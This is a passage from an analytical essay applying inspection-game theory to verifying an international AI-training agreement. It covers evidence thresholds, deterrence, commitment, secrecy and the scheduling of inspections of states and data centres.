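A "guilty" reading from the improved indicator is much stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 7.6 instead of 1.5. But the state knows about the improvement and is deterred by it, so it cheats far less often. The prior odds of a violation fall by more than the likelihood ratio rises, so after a "guilty" reading the inspector is reasonably less sure that the state cheated than it was with the worse indicator.

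The effect is limited to cases where the improved indicator reads "guilty", which are only about 18% of the total. In the other 82%, the inspector can be 97% sure that the state complied, whereas before the improvement it could only have guessed. The example proves only that such a reversal is possible, and O'Neill does not claim that it is common.

Similarly, when the sensor noise halves in the running example, violations become almost 200 times rarer. False alarms fall by roughly the same factor, so about 70% of the inspector's responses still hit innocent states, compared with 80% before. The detection rate stays at about one third. A government that judged the new sensors by their detection rate or by how convincing their alarms were would conclude that they had hardly helped, even though violations and accusations had both become much rarer.

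A better monitoring system can lead to more cheating. In O'Neill's second example, the new indicator is slightly more likely to detect a violation (46% instead of 44%) and half as likely to give a false alarm (10% instead of 20%). The inspector responds by accusing more cautiously. The chance that it accuses an innocent state falls from 24% to 10%, while the chance that it accuses a violator falls only from 46.7% to 46.2%. That small loss of deterrence raises the violation rate from 12.5% to 14.3%. Both sides still prefer the new indicator, so a rise in violations does not by itself show that a change in monitoring was a mistake.

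O'Neill also considers a case in which the same fact seems to count both for and against a violation. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a flash near southern Africa that looked like a nuclear explosion. One argument against a secret test was that the unusually rough ocean there made it an odd place to hold one. But a state that wanted to hide a test might choose it because nobody would expect a test there. O'Neill's model supports the first argument. If a violation becomes harder to carry out, the state is less likely to attempt it, so the inspector should demand more evidence before accusing, whatever the quality of its sensors.

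## Where the probability of a violation comes from

In the running example, an analyst put the prior probability of a violation at 5%, while it was 1.2% in the equilibrium of the game with fallible evidence. Suppose the twelve readings average 0.5, the value expected from a violation. The likelihood ratio is then 4.5, so the posterior is 19% with the analyst's prior and 5% with the equilibrium prior. Since the costs justify a response above 10%, an inspector using the analyst's prior would respond, while one with the same readings and costs but the equilibrium prior would not.

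The analyst can estimate the probability from anything known about the particular government, such as its record, its internal politics or what intelligence agencies have learned of its plans, whereas the equilibrium probability depends only on the payoffs. But an estimate based on how often states cheated in the past reflects the thresholds that inspectors used then, and states may behave differently under a new threshold.

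### Tsebelis and the weather

Tsebelis (1989) argues in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* that it is a mistake to assign a fixed probability to an opponent's conduct. He calls this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone until he found a footprint.

Standard decision theory assumes that the probabilities do not depend on the act chosen. Someone without an umbrella can decide whether to go out by weighting the payoffs by the chance of rain, because it rains just as often whether or not people stay at home. The assumption fails for a driver deciding whether to speed. The police prefer to patrol when people speed and to save the effort when they don't, so the chance of meeting them depends on what drivers do.

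For the simple game in which an inspection always reveals the truth, Tsebelis derives a violation rate that can be written as

violation rate = W / (W + G)

where W is what the monitor wastes by inspecting a complier and G is what it gains by inspecting a violator instead of staying at home. In the earlier two-by-two example, W was 0.9 and G was 8.1, which gives 10%. The penalty does not appear in the formula, and Tsebelis concludes that raising it does not reduce violations, as in that example. Rewards for compliance do not appear in it either. If an AI agreement gave compliant states access to shared chips, this model would predict fewer inspections and just as much cheating. To reduce cheating, one would have to change the monitor's payoffs, for example by making inspections cheaper.

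As evidence, Tsebelis cites a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found the research on penalties too weak to confirm that they deter crime. This gives his claim little support, because legislatures often raise penalties in response to rising crime, as he notes, and this could hide a real deterrent effect.

### When heavier penalties do work

The result holds only where both sides randomize between their actions, which requires a penalty larger than the gain from cheating. Tsebelis accepts this in his discussion of economic sanctions. If sanctions hurt the target less than the forbidden conduct benefits it, the target violates every time. In the two-by-two example, raising the penalty past that point would cut the probability of a violation from 100% to 10%, and further increases would have no effect.

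It also requires that the penalty make no difference to the monitor. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, describe a game in which the inspector keeps the fine, as the Munich transport company did. The violation rate is then

c / (λ(l + f))

where c is the cost of an inspection, λ here is the probability that an inspection catches a violator, l is the violator's profit and f is the fine. With invented values of 0.3 for c, 0.8 for λ, 1 for l and 2 for f, the rate is 12.5%. Doubling the fine lowers it to 7.5%. International sanctions usually work the other way, because they also hurt the country that imposes them. If punishing a violator cost the inspector 3 in the two-by-two example, the violation rate would rise from 10% to 15%. A harsher sanction could therefore increase cheating if it made the inspector more reluctant to look.

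The order of moves also affects the probability of a violation. Tsebelis claims that his frequencies still hold when the target of sanctions acts first and the other country then decides whether to punish. This seems wrong if the second country can see what the target did. By his own assumptions, the second country would rather punish a violation than ignore it, so the target should expect any violation to be punished and should therefore comply. Cheating remains tempting when the evidence is poor, as in the running example, or when the inspector must decide whether to look before it has any evidence. An inspector can also change the outcome by moving first and committing to a strategy. In *Recursive inspection games*, the state cheats some of the time unless the inspector commits to the random schedule it would have used anyway, in which case the state complies as long as inspections remain.

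Tsebelis also argues that the players need not know each other's payoffs exactly, since as their uncertainty shrinks to zero, their behaviour approaches the same equilibrium. But rival governments may be very uncertain about each other's payoffs. Suppose the state in the two-by-two example knows only that an inspection costs the inspector between 0 and 1.8, with every value equally likely. The violation rate is then 6.7%, and doubling the penalty lowers it to 4%. If the range is only 0.81 to 0.99, doubling the penalty lowers the rate from 9.7% to 9.4%, which is close to what Tsebelis predicts.

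His claim about penalties is therefore a poor guide to treaties. When the evidence was fallible and the cutoff could be moved, doubling the penalty halved the violation rate, even though both sides knew all the payoffs. The more basic objection still holds, because in all these variants the violation rate depends on what the state expects the inspector to do.

### Using the inspector's own beliefs

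Seven years earlier, Kadane and Larkey (1982) had defended the opposite view in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*. They apply to games the subjective theory of probability, in which a probability is a person's degree of belief. A player should use whatever it knows to form beliefs about what the opponent will do, and choose the action with the highest expected payoff. They complain that the search for "solution concepts" such as equilibrium blurs the difference between how people should play and how they do play. On this view, an inspector that has good reason to think a government reckless or badly informed should not assume that it will play its equilibrium strategy.

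In a reply in the same journal, *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, the game theorist John Harsanyi (1982) argues that rejecting equilibrium means ignoring the information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He thinks the theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they do not expect full rationality.

The two positions are closer than they look, because an inspector can believe that the other side will react to the inspector's threshold, and Harsanyi argues that such a belief is often justified. In practice, it is worth checking whether a prior is consistent with the rule it leads to. The 5% prior leads to a rule under which a state with the payoffs assumed earlier gains nothing by cheating, so such a state would comply if it anticipated the rule. The analyst can still defend the 5%, but only by arguing that about one state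 in twenty would cheat anyway, because it misjudges the inspector or does not care about the penalty.

A prior can also be too low to be consistent. With a prior of 0.5%, the inspector would catch so few violations that a state would gain about 0.46 on average by cheating. That prior makes sense only if hardly any state would cheat for that gain.

### When some states always cheat

Models with several types of state can accommodate both the analyst and the game theorist. Some states never cheat, perhaps because their laws or officials would prevent it. Others always cheat, perhaps because they think winning an AI race is worth any sanction. The rest decide by comparing the payoffs used so far. The inspector does not know which type it faces, a situation that game theorists call incomplete information. In a 1991 paper, Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir combined incomplete information with an inspector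 that announces its strategy. *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources* (2025) instead makes each side uncertain about the other's resources, which in an AI agreement could be the number of undeclared chips.

Suppose 1% of states are determined violators and the other 99% calculate. In equilibrium, the total share of states that cheat is still 1.2%, as it was without determined violators. If the calculating states cheated as often as before, the total would be about 2.2%, and the inspector would lower its cutoff. They would then cheat less often until the total was back at 1.2%. In the new equilibrium, only about one calculating state in 560 cheats.

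Among 10,000 such states, 100 are determined violators, 18 are calculating states that cheat and 9,882 comply. The inspector responds to 34 of the determined violators, 6 of the other cheats and 154 innocent states. About 80% of alarms are therefore false, as before, but 85% of the correct ones involve determined violators. A sanction that works by making cheating unprofitable would do little against these states. The inspector would need a response that stops the training run or offsets the advantage it brings.

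The next table varies the mix of states. In the first four rows, every state that is not a determined violator calculates whether to cheat. In the last row, 0.5% calculate and the rest never cheat.

| Determined violators | Violation rate | Likelihood-ratio cutoff | Detection | Share of responses that hit an innocent state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.2% | 9.3 | 34% | 80% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 9.3 | 34% | 80% |
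| 2% | 2% | 5.4 | 46% | 78% |
| 5% | 5% | 2.1 | 67% | 73% |
| None, and few states calculate | 0.5% | 22 | 18% | 82% |

If more than 1.2% of states are determined to violate, their presence keeps the inspector alert enough to deter all the others. The violation rate then equals the share of determined violators, and the cost-ratio rule applies with that share as the prior. If the share is below 1.2%, states that calculate whether to violate bring the total rate up to 1.2%, provided there are enough of them. The violation rate could therefore be the analyst's 5% or the equilibrium's 1.2%, depending on how many states cannot be deterred.

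Past violations may not settle that question. The first two rows have the same violation rate, so data on how often states cheated could not distinguish them. A change in the penalty might distinguish them. If the penalty doubled, violations would fall to 0.6% in the first case but only to 1% in the second, because the determined violators would carry on.

In an agreement between two powers there is no population to count, so the 1% is how likely the inspector thinks it is that this particular government would cheat whatever the consequences. The arithmetic is the same, but the figure is a judgement about a few leaders, and nobody can check it against an observed frequency.

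### Choosing the threshold for its effect on behaviour

All the rules so far depend on how likely it is that the state cheated. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, argues that a legal system should usually set its evidence threshold according to how the threshold changes people's behaviour beforehand instead. A lower threshold deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless acts that courts could mistake for harmful ones, an effect he calls chilling.

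In his model, people act when their private benefit exceeds the expected sanction, which is the probability that the authorities notice the act, times the probability that a court then finds the person liable, times the size of the sanction. If a slightly lower threshold raises the expected sanction for a harmful act from 100 to 110, it deters people whose benefit lies between those figures. If the act does 300 of harm, society gains about 195 for each one deterred, the harm avoided less the benefit forgone. If the same change raises the expected sanction for harmless acts from 10 to 12, society loses about 11 for each harmless act deterred. The lower threshold is then worthwhile unless it deters about 18 or more harmless acts for every harmful one.

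The number of acts of each kind that a lower threshold discourages depends on how many people are nearly indifferent between acting and not acting. If nearly everyone already complies, or nearly everyone would cheat at either threshold, lowering the threshold deters almost nobody. The calculation doesn't use the probability that the accused is guilty, and the best threshold can be far above or below the one that a fixed posterior probability of guilt would give.

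Earlier models left out chilling. *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* (Kaplow, 2011) reports that in those models the best burden of proof maximises the difference between the chance of punishing the guilty and the chance of punishing the innocent. In the running example, whatever the prior, that difference is largest at a likelihood ratio of 1, where it is 62 percentage points (81% minus 19%).

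Kaplow also explains why the share of correct accusations is a bad measure of a legal system. If deterrence were perfect, every finding of liability would be a mistake, because nobody would have broken the law. Courts that punished people at random would always be correct if everyone broke the law. An inspector may therefore be doing its job well even if 80% of its alarms are false, provided that both alarms and violations are rare.

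To apply this to an AI agreement, suppose a developer in a complying state wants to run permitted but irregular experiments. The experiments would raise its average power reading by 0.25, half as much as a violation would. As before, a false accusation lowers the payoff by 0.5, with the developer and its government treated as one party. The developer will drop the experiments if they are worth less than the expected loss from the added risk of an accusation. The last column of the table assumes that the value of such experiments ranges from 0 to 0.2, with all values equally common.

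| Likelihood-ratio cutoff | False alarms without the work | False alarms with the work | Value below which developers drop it | Share of projects dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.3 | 1.6% | 10% | 0.04 | 21% |
| 3.9 | 5% | 22% | 0.08 | 42% |
| 2.1 | 10% | 33% | 0.12 | 59% |
| 1 | 19% | 50% | 0.15 | 77% |

Lowering the cutoff from the equilibrium value of 9.3 to the analyst's 2.1 would nearly triple the permitted work that developers abandon. An inspector that counted only false accusations would miss this loss, because abandoned projects never set off an alarm. A rival power might not mind the loss, or might even welcome it. But the inspected state would foresee it during negotiations and could hold out for a higher cutoff or refuse to sign.

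Kaplow points out that a higher threshold can increase the number of mistaken punishments, because it encourages more of the ambiguous work and so more innocent parties produce suspicious evidence. That does not happen here. If half of all complying states have such a project, about 5% of complying states face a false accusation at the cutoff of 9.3, compared with about 15% at 2.1. The 5% is still three times the rate in the original example, which assumed that permitted work never looks like a violation. Letting developers declare irregular work in advance would reduce both problems, since the inspector could then compare the reading with a higher expected level.

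Kaplow makes an exception for decisions about future conduct, such as whether to license a drug, where the authority should weigh the probability of harm against the consequences of each mistake, much as the cost-ratio rule does. A response to a suspected training run can address both future and past conduct. Halting the run prevents future harm, while sanctions for the part already completed mainly deter others. This is a reason to consider separate thresholds for halting and for sanctions, although developers who expect a halt will also avoid work that could be mistaken for a violation.

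A threshold chosen for deterrence is hard to use in practice because the state has already complied or cheated by the time the inspector has its readings, and the inspector's decision cannot change that. An inspector free to decide at that point will base the decision on the probability of a violation given the readings and on the harm a wrong decision would do, and a state that knows this will plan accordingly. Kaplow's threshold can influence the state only if the inspector commits to it beforehand and the state believes the inspector will keep to it.

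## Announcing the threshold in advance

The mathematician Michael Maschler introduced commitment into inspection games in 1966. In his version, the inspector announces its strategy before the state acts and then has to follow it. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. In a 1967 sequel, he studied how the result depends on the inspector's detectors.

In the earlier two-by-two game, the inspector checked a third of the time, the state cheated 10% of the time, and the inspector lost 0.9 on average. If the inspector instead announces that it will check with probability one third, and leaves each decision to a random device that it cannot override, the state still expects 0 whether it complies or cheats. But if the state cheated, the inspector could announce 34% instead, which would make compliance strictly better. *Recursive inspection games* explains that the state therefore complies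 at exactly one third in the only equilibrium where both sides respond sensibly to every possible announcement. The inspector then loses only the 0.3 on average that comes from inspecting, and the state is no worse off than before.

### The deterrence condition

When the evidence is fallible, the inspector announces a threshold instead of an inspection rate. Let d be the state's gain from an undetected violation, b its loss if caught and h the harm of a false accusation. The state complies if a violation brings it no more on average than compliance:

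dβ − b(1 − β) ≤ −hα

which rearranges to

β ≤ (b − hα) / (b + d)

In the running example, d is 1, b is 2 and h is 0.5. The highest cutoff that satisfies the condition is the equilibrium cutoff found earlier, a likelihood ratio of 9.3, with a false-alarm rate of 1.6% and a miss rate of 66%. Avenhaus shows that an inspector who can commit should announce this cutoff, because the state would cheat every time if it were higher, and lowering it would mean accusing more innocent states without deterring any more cheating.

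False accusations appear in the condition because they make compliance less attractive. According to Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), the standard economic theory of law enforcement holds that wrongful convictions harm deterrence as much as wrongful acquittals do. That is correct here if h equals b + d, meaning that an innocent state loses as much from an accusation as a guilty one does. Raising h from 0.5 to 3 would make the two losses equal but lower the cutoff only from 9.3 to 8.7.

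The next table compares the two versions of the game for 1,000 states.

| | Without commitment | With commitment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood-ratio cutoff | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Violations | 11.8 | 0 |
| Missed violations | 7.8 | 0 |
| Innocent states punished | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| Inspector's loss from errors | 86 | 16 |
| Average payoff to a state | −0.008 | −0.008 |

Commitment cuts the inspector's loss by four fifths, even though the inspector uses the same threshold and punishes about as many innocent states. The whole gain comes from deterring violations. The true gain is larger, because these figures leave out the harm a violation does even when the inspector responds in time.

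Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, extend the result to tests over several periods, and report that various international safeguards systems already notify states of their procedures. The prediction of full compliance also fits experience better than the prediction that some cheating always remains. Avenhaus and Canty (1996), in *Inspector Leadership*, observe that inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases.

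### Leaving a margin

At the best cutoff, the state is indifferent between complying and cheating, so a small mistake about its payoffs can greatly increase the loss. If the inspector sets the cutoff slightly too high, every state with these payoffs cheats, and the loss rises from 16 to about 6,000 per 1,000 states. A sensible inspector would announce a somewhat lower cutoff. The table shows how large a gain from cheating each cutoff can deter, with the penalties unchanged.

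| Announced α | Likelihood-ratio cutoff | Largest gain deterred | Loss per 1,000 states if all comply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 12.5 | 0.76 | 10 |
| 1.6% | 9.3 | 1.0 | 16 |
| 2% | 7.8 | 1.2 | 20 |
| 5% | 3.9 | 2.2 | 50 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 4.0 | 100 |

An inspector that announces the conventional 5% threshold could underestimate the state's gain by half and still deter the state. Its loss would be 50, compared with 86 for an inspector that knows the payoffs exactly but cannot commit to a threshold.

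This margin is useful because, as Avenhaus and Krieger acknowledge, analysts can often estimate such payoffs only very roughly or not at all. They add that a required detection probability can replace the payoffs of one state, but not those of several states with different incentives. Some IAEA administrators tried to use one anyway, and the American statistician Carl Bennett commented that they wanted "a technical solution of a political problem".

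### When every alarm is false

Suppose the announced rule works and every state complies. One state's twelve readings for the year average 0.7, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 15, so the rule requires a response. But the inspector knows that the rule has deterred everyone, so its prior probability of a violation is zero, and no likelihood ratio can raise a prior of zero. The inspector would therefore rather do nothing, and a state that foresees this will cheat. Full compliance was impossible without commitment for the same reason.

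The alarm also does not prove that the rule has failed. Because 1.6% of complying states set one off, an alarm is unsurprising even if nobody cheats. The accused government could correctly make this argument itself.

If violations are fully deterred, the inspector has no reason to respond to an alarm, so something other than its belief about the accused state has to make it act. Without commitment, this problem doesn't arise, because the 1.2% violation rate is just high enough to make an alarm at the cutoff worth responding to. O'Neill's example, in which better monitoring made a "guilty" reading less convincing, is a milder case of the same problem.

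### Iklé and the states that do nothing

An inspector may also fail to respond when it is sure that a state has cheated. Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, drew attention to this problem in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?". He had already argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the research institute RAND (Ikle, 1960), that the risk of detection deters a state from cheating only if it expects the consequences to outweigh the gains.

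In the running example, the inspector detects 34% of violations, which is barely enough to deter states even if it answers every alarm. If states expect it to answer only half of its alarms, it has to lower its cutoff from 9.3 to about 2.0 to deter them. Alarms against complying states then rise from 1.6% to about 10%, and the inspector would punish half of the complying states that set off an alarm.

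*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) summarises why Iklé expected injured states to hold back. A government may consider other long-term policies more important than countering a violation that has already succeeded. World opinion forgets quickly, and a violator can exploit the weaknesses of international organisations.

Iklé also distinguished military responses that only restore the situation that existed before the agreement from those that also punish the violator. He thought restoration alone would deter poorly, because a violator that expects nothing worse may as well try. The deterrence condition supports him, because if a caught violator ends up no worse off than if it had complied, b is zero, and no test that sometimes misses a violation can deter violations.

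Restoration can still deter a state that values the agreement. Suppose the agreement is worth 0.5 to the state and any accusation ends it, so that b and h are both 0.5. The inspector then has to detect about 71% of violations, which means falsely accusing about 12% of complying states. Resuming AI training after a rival breaks a pause would be a form of restoration, and a later section discusses whether a threat to do so is credible.

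Punishment deters better, but Iklé wrote that to impose it, the injured state must accept both a greater economic burden for defence and the risk of more intense military competition. If these drawbacks outweigh what the response would achieve, stronger evidence will not change the state's decision.

Forty years later, Roberts finds that governments had many more tools for dealing with violations, including specialised treaty bodies and a larger role for the UN Security Council. But agreements with many members created a new difficulty, because a violation may threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's. He also says that many allies came to distrust American evidence after the Reagan administration failed to convince them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical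 and biological weapons. He suspects that some of them found it easier to dispute the evidence than to help punish a violation.

### Making the response believable

A treaty could make the response automatic, for example by having sanctions begin after an alarm unless the parties agree to stop them. Nobody would then have to decide to punish a state that is probably innocent. But with a false-alarm rate of 1.6% a year, two powers that inspect each other and never cheat would have about a 27% chance of at least one false trigger within ten years. That risk may be too high if the trigger ends the agreement. The governments that wrote the trigger can also suspend it, and both will want to if they believe the alarm is false. Requiring other members to consent to a suspension would help, although they may think the alarm is false too. A later section considers which triggers would suit an AI agreement.

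The inspector could instead leave the decision to someone more willing to act. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, discusses proposals of this kind for nuclear weapons, including one to give German troops control of them on the theory that they would be less reluctant than Americans to use them. In the running example, a delegate who minds false alarms a tenth as much as the inspector does would reduce the violation rate from 1.2% to 0.12% at the same cutoff. The rate would not reach zero, because even this delegate would not punish a state they knew to be innocent.

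Such a delegate is also dangerous if it misjudges the state. If it believed the analyst's 5% prior, it would apply a cutoff of 0.21 and punish about half of all complying states. An international agency might be safer if its staff's careers depended on applying the published rule correctly, whatever they thought of the accused state. But governments would still have to impose most of the punishment, so delegating the finding would not solve Iklé's problem.

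An inspector that expects many future cases may respond as announced in order to protect its reputation. If states stop believing the announcement after one failure to respond, the game returns to the equilibrium without commitment, and the inspector's expected loss rises by 0.07 per state per year. Responding to a false alarm carries a loss of 1, which equals about fourteen years of that increase for one state. An inspector with a single rival would therefore respond only if it discounted the future by less than about 7% a year, whereas one inspecting twenty states would recover the loss within a year. This is discouraging for an AI agreement between two powers, especially if they expect the technology to make the agreement obsolete within a few years.

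Repeated cases can also improve the evidence. Rubinstein's *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses* (1979) considers offences that may be accidental, such as a taxpayer failing to declare some income. If there is only one case, leniency encourages deliberate evasion. Over many cases, the authorities can forgive occasional offences and punish only taxpayers who offend more often than accidents would explain. Tax authorities can let some evasion pass while they learn, but an inspector facing a violation that becomes irreversible in 14 months cannot wait for many cases.

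The last possibility is that the inspector never becomes certain of compliance. As shown earlier, if more than 1.2% of states would cheat whatever the consequences, the inspector has enough reason to answer alarms, and this deters all the other states without any commitment. But the inspector's doubt about a particular state fades as years pass without an alarm. Suppose the inspector thinks there is a 2% chance that a government is determined to cheat every year. One year without an alarm reduces that to about 1.1%, which is too low to justify answering alarms. Starting from 5%, it takes two such years. A change of government could renew the doubt, but the inspector cannot count on one.

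### Whether to publish the exact threshold

If the inspector publishes the threshold, a state can work out which violations are worth the risk. In the running example, suppose a state could carry out a violation half as large for half the gain, with the same penalty if caught. At the threshold of 9.3, the inspector would detect it only about 10% of the time, so the state would gain 0.25 on average. To deter the smaller violation too, the inspector would have to lower the threshold to about 4.1 and accept a false-alarm rate of 4.7%.

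Keeping the threshold secret would not solve this. In the game without commitment, the state never sees the cutoff but infers it from the inspector's incentives, and some states cheat. A secret rule also makes commitment harder, because outsiders cannot check whether the inspector followed it.

Choosing the cutoff at random does not help either, because in this example a fixed cutoff on the sum of the readings is the best test against a steady violation of any size. Suppose the inspector secretly uses a false-alarm rate of 0.5% in half of all cases and 2.6% in the other half, which averages to the same 1.6%. The inspector would then detect 31% of full violations instead of 34%, and 9.3% of half-size ones instead of 9.9%.

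Keeping the readings secret is more useful than keeping the threshold secret. Suppose the state can see the readings as they arrive and cares only about the total size of its violation. It could comply for six months and then cheat at twice the usual rate if the readings so far had been low. If their sum was one standard deviation below normal, the inspector would detect the violation only about 5% of the time. Cheating would be profitable in about 57% of years, although the same threshold deters a state that has to decide at the start. Avenhaus and Okada exclude this possibility by assuming that neither side can change its plan once the game begins.

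*Recursive inspection games* suggests what to make public and what to keep secret. Its inspector uses a "roulette wheel" with known odds to decide when to inspect, but the state does not learn the result before it acts. Similarly, the inspector of a data centre could publish its threshold and withhold the readings until the end of the year. It would have to release the readings with any accusation because, according to Iklé, the public must be able to regard the evidence as authoritative and impartial. Withholding the readings would give only partial protection, because the operator knows its own workload and can estimate much of what the meters show.

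## Spreading inspections over time when delay matters

In the running example, the inspector receives monthly readings without any effort. But site visits cost money and disturb workers, so an agreement may allow only a few each year, and the inspector has to decide when to make them.

### Dresher's game

The mathematician Melvin Dresher solved a simple version of this problem in 1962 and suggested using it to verify a nuclear test ban. Avenhaus and Krieger think his model was probably the first true inspection game in the open literature.

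In his game there are n periods and m visits, with fewer visits than periods. The state can violate at most once, and a visit catches the violation only if both happen in the same period. The state sees every visit, so it always knows how many are left. The inspector gets +1 for a caught violation, −1 for an uncaught one and 0 if the state complies throughout, and the state's payoff is the negative of the inspector's.

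Suppose there are two periods and one visit. If the inspector visits in the first period while the state waits, the state can safely violate in the second. If the inspector has saved the visit, the state has to comply in the second period. The inspector's payoffs in the first period are therefore:

| | State waits | State violates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspector visits | −1 | +1 |
| Inspector saves the visit | 0 | −1 |

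Let p be the probability that the inspector visits first. The inspector gets −p on average if the state waits and p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, if the state violates at once. These are equal when p is 1/3, and the game is then worth −1/3 to the inspector. The inspector saves the visit two times out of three because a visit deters the state only until it is used. The state also violates in the first period with probability 1/3. The state complies throughout in 4/9 of cases, cheats successfully in 4/9 and gets caught in 1/9.

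For more periods, the same table applies, except that the entries in the left column become the values of the shorter games that follow. If v(n, m) is the value with n periods and m visits left, then

v(n, m) = [v(n−1, m) + v(n−1, m−1)] / [2 + v(n−1, m) − v(n−1, m−1)]

The recursion starts from v(n, 0) = −1, because a state facing no more visits cheats safely, and v(n, n) = 0, because a state facing a visit in every period complies. With twelve periods, the value is −0.85 for one visit, −0.55 for three and −0.18 for six.

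Von Stengel extends the game in *Recursive inspection games* to a state that can violate several times, with a different reward each time. The state keeps what it has already gained if the inspector catches it later. He assumes that the penalty is proportional to the reward at stake. The probability of a visit then depends only on how many periods and visits are left, not on how many violations the state has committed or still plans. This is useful because an inspector rarely learns what happened in the periods it skipped. He proves that only proportional penalties have this property in his model.

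Suppose there are three periods, one visit and two possible violations, and the penalty for each violation equals its reward. The inspector visits in the first period with probability 1/4, whatever the rewards are. If the first violation is worth 1 and the second 4, the state gains 1.5 on average. If the order is reversed, it gains 2.25. A hidden training run resembles the first case, since most of its value comes at the end. But the assumption about penalties fits such a run badly, because other governments would be unlikely to punish a state lightly just because its run was only halfway through.

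### Measuring the time to detection

In Dresher's game, the inspector catches a violation at once or never. In other models, the outcome depends on how long the violation goes undetected. Diamond (1982) solved one in which a thorough year-end inspection finds any violation, and the inspector can also make earlier visits that find any violation already under way. At the start of the year, the inspector fixes the dates of these visits and the state fixes the date of its violation. The state cannot see the visits. Diamond applied the model to machines that may fail unnoticed. There is no opponent in that case, but an engineer can plan for the worst by assuming that failures will come at the most damaging moment.

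Let the year run from 0 to 1 and suppose there is one earlier visit. If the inspector always makes it in the middle of the year, the state can start cheating in January or just after the visit. In both cases, the violation goes undetected for half a year.

Diamond's inspector instead chooses the date t at random, with probability density 1/(1 − t) between 0 and 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. A state that waits a moment longer before starting its violation loses that moment of undetected time. It gains only if the visit happens in that moment, because it then goes undetected until the end of the year, which adds 1 − t. The loss equals the expected gain when the density times (1 − t) equals 1, which gives the density above. The total probability reaches 1 at 1 − 1/e, so no visit takes place after that.

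If the state starts at time s, its expected undetected time is

(1 − s) × [−ln(1 − s)] + ∫ (t − s)/(1 − t) dt

where the integral runs from s to 1 − 1/e. The first term covers a visit that has already taken place and the integral one that is still to come. The integral equals (1 − s)[1 + ln(1 − s)] − (1 − 1/e − s), so the logarithms cancel and the sum is 1/e for every s up to 1 − 1/e. A state that starts later has less than 1/e of the year left. The expected undetected time is therefore at most 0.37 years, or 4.4 months, compared with 6 months for the fixed visit. The state can guarantee itself the same 4.4 months by starting at once with probability 1/e and otherwise at a suitably random date.

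The inspector can draw a number U uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and visit at time 1 − e^(−U). If nobody can enter the site on that date, Avenhaus and Krieger suggest using the nearest possible one.

With k visits before the final inspection, the expected delay under Diamond's solution is close to 1/(2k + 2/3) of a year. If the state can see the visits, the inspector does best by spacing them evenly, which gives a delay of 1/(k + 1) of a year.

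| Visits before the final inspection | Months undetected, visits hidden | Months undetected, visits visible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.4 | 6 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

With many visits, hiding them roughly halves the delay. But Diamond's solution sets all the dates with a single random draw. With two visits, the first falls in the first five months and the second between months 5.0 and 9.4, and an early first visit means an early second one. A state that noticed the first visit could therefore calculate the date of the second.

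### Visits that the state can see

A state knows about an unannounced visit once the inspectors arrive. In *Playing for Time* (2005), Avenhaus and Canty assume that the state sees each visit and then decides whether to start cheating. With one visit, the inspector's best strategy is a fixed date, whereas the date has to be random if the state cannot see the visit.

Suppose the inspector makes no mistakes during the visit, and the state starts its violation at the beginning of January with probability 1/2 and otherwise waits until just after the visit. If the visit takes place at time t, measured in years, the violation goes undetected for an average of t/2 + (1 − t)/2 = 1/2 year, whatever the value of t. A visit in the middle of the year guarantees that the delay is never longer than half a year, so the inspector gains nothing by choosing a random date.

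The state is also harder to deter if it can see the visit. Suppose its gain from a violation is proportional to the time the violation goes undetected, and it incurs a fixed penalty on detection. The penalty must exceed the gain from six undetected months to deter a state that sees the visit, but only the gain from 4.4 months if the state does not see it.

### Whether false alarms change the schedule

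Now suppose that a visible visit can produce a false alarm with probability α and miss a violation with probability β. Let a full year of undetected cheating be worth 1 to the state, and let a false alarm cost it f. From Avenhaus's solution,

date of the visit = (1 − β − fα) / (2 − β)

average time undetected if the state cheats = 1 / (2 − β)

penalty needed for deterrence = (1 + fα) / (2 − β)

The best date for an inspection is earlier when false alarms are possible. A state that waits until after the visit to cheat is still innocent when the inspectors come, so it risks a false alarm. This makes waiting less attractive, and an earlier visit offsets that risk by leaving more of the year for cheating afterwards.

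To put numbers on this, suppose one visit provides evidence as strong as all twelve readings in the running example, and f is 0.25.

| α | β | Date of the visit (months into the year) | Average months undetected | Penalty needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 72% | 2.6 | 9.4 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 47% | 4.1 | 7.8 | 0.66 |
| 10% | 33% | 4.7 | 7.2 | 0.61 |
| 33% | 10% | 5.2 | 6.3 | 0.57 |

The false-alarm probability α has little direct effect on the schedule. At an α of 5%, the risk of a false alarm moves the visit forward by only about three days, while the risk of a miss moves it forward by almost two months. The choice of α matters mainly because a lower α means a higher β, the probability of a miss. An inspector that insists on a 1% false-alarm rate would leave violations undetected for three months longer than one that accepts 33%.

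Accepting more false alarms does not always improve deterrence, however. Above a false-alarm rate of about 35%, the penalty needed to deter cheating starts to rise again, because false alarms make complying less attractive. Avenhaus and Krieger find a similar problem when the visits are hidden. Some states comply only if the false-alarm rate is neither too low nor too high, and others cheat whatever the rate.

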